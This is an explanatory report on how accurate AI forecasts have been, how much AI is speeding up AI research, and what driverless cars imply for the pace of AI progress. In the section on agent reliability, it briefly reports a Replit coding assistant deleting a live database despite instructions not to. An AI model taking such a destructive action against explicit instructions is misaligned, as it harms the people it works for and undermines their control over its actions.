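Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose better methods account for a share s of normal progress and growing compute accounts for the rest. If compute grows as before, methods must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double total progress. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and two and a half times as fast if s is two thirds.

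Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

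The agreement is striking, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools are far better now. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models from the same year, though on a single task with an easily measured result.

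Cotra's tenfold figure is also very sensitive to how much progress has accelerated. If it has accelerated by a factor of 1.4, as METR finds when it includes every developer, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast (with s at one half), and the same model implies about three times as much labour.

Others doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have contributed. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, but the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may just have been later to get the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

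A single unusually large model could produce part of the apparent acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted in the spring that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it was much bigger, and no company can make such a jump in size every few months. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes some acceleration.

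The redacted evidence may well answer these objections. METR's researchers saw it and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which gives their conclusion some weight. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although Anthropic thought they had not.

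As AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on whether each doubling of ability takes less or more time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, an unlimited number would fit into three years, though some physical limit would intervene first. If each takes 10 percent more time, progress gradually slows, even though AI is doing more of the research than ever. These two cases would be very hard to tell apart from a year of noisy scores.

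Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment makes it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more likely that this will lead to runaway progress. Progress has doubled without a shortage of compute for experiments holding it back, which refutes the economists who expected that shortage to slow progress immediately. The shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In Cotra's simple model, if the supply of compute for experiments stopped growing, each doubling in the rate of discovery would require four times as much research labour, so two doublings would require sixteen times as much.

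## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 2020?

A forecast of a test score by a stated date is easy to grade, and several groups have collected such forecasts about AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest with cash prizes in 2021. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) took part in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports its first results. In 2025, the institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

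The table also covers two other surveys, one of 421 people who follow AI closely and one of more than 1,000 AI researchers. It also includes AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared many of these forecasts with the results in October 2026. MATH and FrontierMath test mathematics, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, SWE-bench Verified tests programming and Cybench tests computer security.

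| Made | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | It did |
| 2022 | Experts | The same | 8.6% chance | It did |
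| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Yes | It was not |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Year AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Around January 2025 | 421 followers of AI | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Around January 2025 | 421 followers of AI | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Around January 2025 | 421 followers of AI | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
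| April 2025 | AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath score, 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath score, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

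### Scores on tests

Steinhardt's forecasters made their largest error on MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems. The best system solved about 7 percent of them in 2021, and the forecasters expected about 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt thought that forecast surprisingly optimistic. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached about 50 percent in June 2022. The forecasters were too optimistic, however, about how quickly image recognition programs would get better at resisting pictures altered to fool them.

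In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 percent to the scores that AI later achieved on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Experts gave 21, 25 and 44 percent. The three mistakes are related, because improvements in the same language models produced all three results.

The same people overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

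The 421 followers of AI who answered a survey by AI Digest did much better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI.

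LEAP's panellists looked further ahead and did worse. Its experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath, reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, were 55 percent by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. AI had passed both by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to similar errors. He had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, but the score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025. In 2026 it came within three points of the 97 percent he had forecast for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, which was above the average for every group on the panel, but the score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

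Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. The ranking of superforecasters, the public and experts has good support because they answered the same questions. The leaders' ranking is less certain because they rarely name a test and a score in their predictions.

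### Did simple extrapolation do better than judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules on the 38 questions with known answers. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than the individual ones, but they did not clearly beat the trend rule.

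This is less damaging to the experts than it looks, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Only a few of the questions were about AI.

The accuracy of a forecast of AI test scores can depend entirely on where the forecaster starts the trend. A score cannot rise above 100 percent, so it makes sense to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem instead. If a model solves a fraction p of the problems, the odds are p/(1 − p). The best FrontierMath score was 2 percent in late 2024, then jumped to 24 percent that December when OpenAI announced a model called o3. A year later it was 40.7 percent.

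A forecaster who started from 24 percent would have seen the odds rise from 0.32 to 0.69, a factor of about 2.2 in a year. Another nine months at that rate gives odds of 1.2, or a score of 55 percent. For a forecaster who started from 2 percent, the odds had risen about 34-fold, and the same method gives a score of about 90 percent. The actual score in September 2026 was 94 percent. Both forecasters would have extended the trend on the same test over almost the same year, and neither could have told from the data whether o3 was a one-off jump or part of the usual pace.

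Todd faced this problem in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent on the logarithmic scale, where progress is steady.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen of the 421 respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, and found that many discussed how hard the test was without extrapolating from its past scores. Many respondents did extrapolate when forecasting AI companies' revenue, assuming that it would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue reached $30.4 billion.

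AI systems may soon make these forecasts better than people do. The ForecastBench test compares AI systems' predictions of world events with those of superforecasters. In February 2026, LEAP published its panellists' views on when AI would overtake the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which organises superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary left out important nuance, and argued for combining people with AI. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

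### Famous problems in mathematics

The least accurate forecast concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do many tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven, and one had been solved by then. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers expected AI to solve such a problem in 27 years, or about 2050, and to prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 22 years.

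AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey's method and lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Todd reports that in the 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences expected AI to solve the famous problem in about 2054. So the expected date became slightly later during a year of rapid progress.

Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the effort used up to 10,000 AI agents working together and many millions of dollars of computing. In October, OpenAI released 377 more results.

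Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

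The large human contribution to the Riemann proof is only a weak defence of the 2054 forecast. In Quanta Magazine's account, relayed by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance, but most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt.

Other forecasters were less wrong than the researchers:

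- LEAP's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people had a median of December 2035 and gave about a one-in-four chance of it happening before 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter condition, since the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal.
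- Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027.

One of the few people who saw it coming was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025.

Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but there is still a gap. FrontierMath also includes 49 problems that mathematicians had not solved, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) records that ten of these had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. That is 20 percent, compared with 94 percent on the problems with known answers. Surprisingly, the success rate did not drop much with importance. AI had a part in solving 6 of the 22 problems rated "moderately interesting", 2 of 18 "solid results", 1 of 6 "major advances" and 1 of 3 "breakthroughs". With so few problems, we can conclude only that an important problem isn't necessarily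 out of reach.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was clearly wrong. At that point the best AI still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as one of four misses, alongside one hit. Another miss is Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he seems to have been early, at least about firms like his own. Sam Altman of OpenAI also gets a miss for AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, though he wrote only that this "may" happen.

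The other miss dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this by headcount, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do, which is what he predicted.

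The score was still one hit in five in the AI Forecast Ledger's September issue. That is poor, but the site chooses the loudest predictions it can find, which are likely to be the boldest, and gives no credit for being nearly right. It was too generous with its one hit. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, with predicting the Olympiad gold medal because he had a bet on it with Paul Christiano, but he had only given it a higher probability than Christiano did.

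AI 2027 is a better test of fast forecasts because it made so many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how quickly each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, which they had helped write. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months (33/0.65) and happen in mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would move the event to the end of 2028.

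The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The group sorted the predictions into categories before averaging, so that a topic with many predictions would not dominate. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The results for time horizons are even less clear. Progress was slightly ahead of what the group's model implied in April 2025, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve the group had published. The two comparisons differ because the published curve contained an error.

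Some things moved faster than in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. But the speed-up of AI research by AI, which matters most to the scenario's authors, was behind the forecast.

Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought progress was ahead of AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

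So forecasters whom many readers considered far too bullish were wrong in both directions within two years. The November correction rests mostly on one estimate, and METR's critics have offered other explanations for the same data. If the critics are right, the August forecast wasn't so bad.

### Money, work and Gary Marcus

Forecasters also underestimated how much people would pay for AI. The 421 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI to have a combined revenue rate of $16 billion a year at the end of 2025, about half the actual figure. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

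AI use at work spread a little faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 percent. LEAP's median expert expected it to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030.

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they have been right. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Many of these forecasters expected rapid progress on tests but thought businesses would be slow to change. Someone could also have been right for a bad reason, by expecting AI to be too weak to affect jobs much.

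By contrast, the 421 forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. It thinks the survey largely supports this, except on revenue. Companies do not usually multiply their spending on something useless, although some of the money may be going on experiments they will later drop.

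Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known of the sceptics, called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", but it came true in little over a year. He argues that language models learn patterns in text without building a reliable picture of the world, which is why they invent facts and fail in unfamiliar situations. He thinks dependable AI will need to combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules.

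Marcus's forecast was badly wrong, but part of his wider argument survives. Lean checks proofs by explicit rules, which is why people can trust 17 million lines that nobody has read. The models are less dependable where no such checker exists, as in much of the office work that METR and Epoch AI have tried to test. However, neural networks still had to find the proof, since a checker can't come up with one, and this counts against Marcus's argument.

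He has made some of this testable. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-worthy books. One of them, translating ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much easier now than it did then.

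In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) is impatient with sceptics who keep choosing a new test after AI passes the old one. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. His criticism is fair when applied to people who said that and have since forgotten it, but Marcus's list stays fixed until 2027.

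### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

People who predicted test scores well don't seem to agree about when advanced AI will arrive. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

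One reason is that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects advanced AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over how much of a real job the tests cover, and another year of scores does little to resolve it.

Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with the risk of catastrophe they assigned to AI, nuclear war or pandemics by 2100. Only 38 questions had been answered, so the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

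It is hard even to find out what experts believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of how likely panellists thought "rapid progress" was. The institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI, but had presented the answers as their own probabilities of rapid progress. Across LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

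More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

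## Does the slow arrival of driverless cars tell us how fast other AI will advance?

People who expect advanced AI to take decades often point to driverless cars, which performed impressively in demonstrations many years before they could carry the public. The most detailed version of this argument is in a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4 percent, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. That is a more demanding standard than advanced AI, because it includes physical work.

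Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat driving as evidence that reliability is far harder than good average performance. Sanders gave a reason in an online discussion of the paper. A program can master Go by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who won. No simulation of traffic is that good, so companies have to drive real cars for millions of miles and pay people to supervise them and label the results. He argued that cars were therefore learning more slowly than human teenagers, despite massive investment. He expected similar trouble wherever an AI has to learn from expensive experience in the real world.

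### Ten steps multiplied together

The paper lists ten things that must all go well by 2043 and multiplies their probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
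| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
| Nor do wars | 70% |
| Nor do pandemics | 90% |
| Nor do severe depressions | 95% |

The first five multiply to 1.1 percent and the last five to 38 percent, which gives 0.4 percent overall.

The steps are not independent, since better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each number to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. They say their 46 percent for chips and electricity would otherwise have been much lower. Several readers still doubted that the two had fully imagined a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded.

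Christiano, who had lost his own bets on driverless cars, objected that many of the steps can make up for one another, a problem that conditional probabilities don't solve. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need, and a sufficiently capable AI could work with existing robot bodies. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring all five to be above theirs. If each is equally likely to be above or below its own average, that method gives 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent, when the actual chance is one half.

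The list also includes five kinds of event that could delay AI and none that could hasten it. One reader added three that could hasten it, each with a 5 percent chance, and the total rose to 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, the total would be about 3 percent.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus cited the unkept promise of driverless cars by 2017 as a reason to distrust that scenario's dates. He then supposed that the scenario needed eight things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent. That gives 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion. The result is this small almost entirely because he assumed independence. If the first had a 5 percent chance and each success made the next 80 percent likely, the probability would be about 1 percent, which is over 200 million times higher.

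Christiano also objected that the paper uses driving as evidence more than once. It cites slow progress on cars as evidence that researchers lack the right algorithms, but its own estimates imply that the computers in cars are far too weak. Suppose driving takes a tenth of the brain, and software is a thousand times more efficient than the paper estimates the brain to be. A car would still need about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and he thought cars had about 10¹⁴. If the paper's estimates were right, driverless cars should have failed with any algorithm, so their failure would be little evidence about algorithms.

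Driverless taxis have since succeeded, using computers that fit in a car. This is evidence against the paper's estimate of the computing power needed for human-level work, but only for driving in mapped areas with occasional remote help.

### Is driving unusually hard?

In 2023, Christiano looked back on his bets and gave several reasons not to expect the rest of AI to advance as slowly as driverless cars. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the important part is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Most jobs aren't like that. Programmers, for example, write tests and think about their code before using it, so they can correct most mistakes before anyone is hurt.

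Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, however, that mistakes in serious software can do as much harm as mistakes in driving, because one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that AI writes code so quickly that if it made one catastrophic mistake in every seven years' worth of human work, the mistake would come in much less than seven years.

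Each is right about a different kind of programming. A person trying out an idea for a website can tolerate bugs that a bank can't. But even a bank's programmers usually have time to test a change before it goes live, while a driverless car approaching a child in the road has to react immediately.

The harm a machine's errors can cause also affects how soon it can be deployed. Starship's delivery robots travel slowly along pavements, so they can do much less damage than a car. The company reported 2 million deliveries by October 2021, when Waymo's public driverless service was still limited to the Phoenix area.

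Christiano also thought that driving might be harder for machines than science or engineering. Driving may seem easy to people only because evolution made them excellent at seeing and reacting quickly. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics while Waymo's cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes, which supports his view.

Another difference, raised by a reader of Christiano's post, is that a car has to carry its computer. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger, but Tesla had set a limit of about 100 watts for its driving computer. The reader estimated that it used 36 watts. Over ten hours of slow driving, it would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1 percent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. Ten times as much computing on the same kind of chip would shorten the car's range by about 6 percent, and a hundred times as much would shorten it by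 about 40 percent. The price of the extra chips might be a bigger obstacle.

The limit still matters for cars already on the road. Teslas with an older computer, Hardware 3, run a "Lite" version of the driving software. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) relays one owner's account of a car running this version hitting a log at 32 mph, though one incident can't show that the older computer was to blame. Unlike these cars, an AI company that needs more computing power can use another data centre, as OpenAI did when it put up to 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem.

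Christiano did think one lesson carries over, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from test scores. He said he had underestimated this gap in other kinds of AI too.

### Do better AI agents become more dependable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for that gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research questions, which required web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made the software tools fail a fifth of the time.

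The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Over the two years, the models succeeded much more often, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research questions. The models handled broken tools well, but rewording a request could still change the outcome. Their confidence did come to match their actual performance more closely.

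This is some evidence that Karpathy is right, but the consistency score can fall even as a model succeeds more often. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times in five has become far more useful, yet its score on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Two sets of tasks are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about AI in general, and companies have released stronger models since.

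Rabanser and colleagues think unreliability matters much less when a person reviews the work. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers could check the code before using it. When an agent acts alone, its mistakes take effect immediately. For example, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### How fast does driving improve?

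METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares AI progress across nine benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer and driving. Time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete.

For many of the benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score. It estimated how long each task would take a person, assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in its own tests, and worked out which horizon would produce the observed score. Some of the human times were rough. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself on 28.

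In science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's supervised driving system improved much more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

METR needed a different method for Tesla, so it estimated the average distance between interventions from a website that combines owners' reports with data from two tracking apps. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway, which average 40 mph over the whole distance. If a car averages 400 miles between interventions, the average time between them is therefore ten hours. If interventions occur at a constant rate, the car has an even chance of needing one within ln 2 (about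 0.69) times that average, so its horizon is 6.9 hours.

These data have several weaknesses. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and if they use it in harder conditions as it improves, the figures will understate its progress. The data also exclude Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary figures. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the driving figure, unlike most of the others, probably doesn't come from the best system.

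Driving was also the only one of the nine that METR measured in everyday use. It measured the others with tests, which are usually easier than real work and easier to train for. Some of the difference between 20 months and four may therefore come from using tests rather than from anything particular to cars. If so, AI's progress in ordinary office work could also be slower than its progress on tests.

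Karpathy's recollections suggest a much faster rate for driving. He describes progress as a "march of nines", from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent, then to 99.9 percent, with each nine taking about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, or about 3.3 halvings, so two or three nines in five years would mean the failure rate halved every six to nine months. He was guessing, but he had seen data that METR had not. The 20-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

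Newer figures for Tesla are for crashes rather than interventions, so they can't extend METR's series. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. However, a raw count can rise because people use the systems more.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Crashes in which an airbag went off reached 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The share of miles driven on city streets also rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year, and harder roads can make a system look worse even while its software improves. Crashes under supervision also depend on the driver, who may be less ready to help when the system rarely needs it.

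### What eleven doublings would take

Small differences in doubling time matter a lot when an improvement takes many doublings. People drive about 2,000 times as far between reported crashes as the driverless car Stanley could be shown, from its test log, to drive between failures. A 2,000-fold improvement takes 11 doublings (2¹¹ = 2,048).

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 11 doublings |
|---|---|---|
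| 20 months | Distance between Tesla interventions | 18 years |
| 7 months | METR's time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 years |
| 4 months | Typical of software and mathematics in METR's comparison | 3.7 years |

Eleven doublings at 20 months each take 18 years and four months. If they began with Stanley's win in October 2005, they would end in February 2024, around the time Waymo established its San Francisco service. The match is partly luck, since the rate comes from a different company's cars in a later period.

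The rows are not quite equivalent. Doubling the distance between failures halves the failure rate, but doubling a model's time horizon cuts the odds that it fails a given task by a factor of only about 1.8, at the average steepness METR found in its own tests. Cutting those odds 2,000-fold would take nearly 13 doublings, or 4.2 years at four months each. This estimate also assumes the curve holds at failure rates much lower than METR has measured.

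How soon people can rely on an AI can depend as much on how reliable it has to be as on how fast it improves. Many jobs need far less than a 2,000-fold improvement. If a job required an AI to fail only a tenth as often, getting there would take about five and a half years at the Tesla rate, or 13 months if failures halved every four months.

### Which jobs resemble driving?

Driving errors can do serious harm, and there is little time to correct them. Driving also takes place in the physical world, and driverless cars need official permission to operate. Few kinds of intellectual work have all of these features.

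| Work | Can someone catch an error in time? | Physical? | Is a licence or permit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Nursing | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Running live computer systems | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Tax and legal advice | Usually, if a professional reviews it | No | Often |
| Writing software | Usually, by testing it | No | Rarely |
| Proving theorems | Yes, with a proof checker | No | No |

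Nursing and management are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR says its benchmarks cover hardly any of their key skills. Nursing is the closest to driving, while management is harder to compare because it may be years before anyone knows whether a decision was a mistake.

Tax and law fall somewhere in between. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (April 2026) reports that AI models scored 60 to 90 percent on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Even a model that scores 90 percent would be useless for filing tax returns unchecked. But an accountant who can check a return in a tenth of the time it takes to prepare one could save a lot of work with such a model. Newer models probably do better, though a licensing body could still require an accountant.

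Choosing what research to do is a doubtful case. Researchers can test a program in minutes but may need months to learn whether a project was worthwhile. AI could therefore improve quickly at carrying out experiments and more slowly at deciding which to run. The part of Sanders's argument that applies here is the difficulty of getting feedback, which isn't limited to physical tasks.

Computers can also master similar tasks many years apart. Chess and Go are both board games with simple rules and no hidden information, yet computers beat the best Go players 19 years after they beat the world chess champion. Driving and law have much less in common, so progress in driving is a weak guide to when AI will master law.

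### What the driverless services change

Driverless cars are no longer a good example of a technology that works in demonstrations but fails as a business, though a sceptic could still use them as one in 2022, when Argo AI closed. Waymo is now in 14 cities by Compton's count. In October it said it had carried hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had started service that year. Most of the forecasts correctly predicted that the capability would come, but got the date wrong.

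Driverless cars arrived with limits that the forecasters seldom mentioned. The cars stay inside mapped zones, and Waymo's were off the freeways again in November. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that companies had only moved the driver out of sight, because remote staff help the cars. The California figures suggest he exaggerated. A car that averages 15 mph and travels about 200 miles between stops that need help would need help roughly once every 13 hours, so one person could assist many cars. His doubts about cost have held up better, since Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California.

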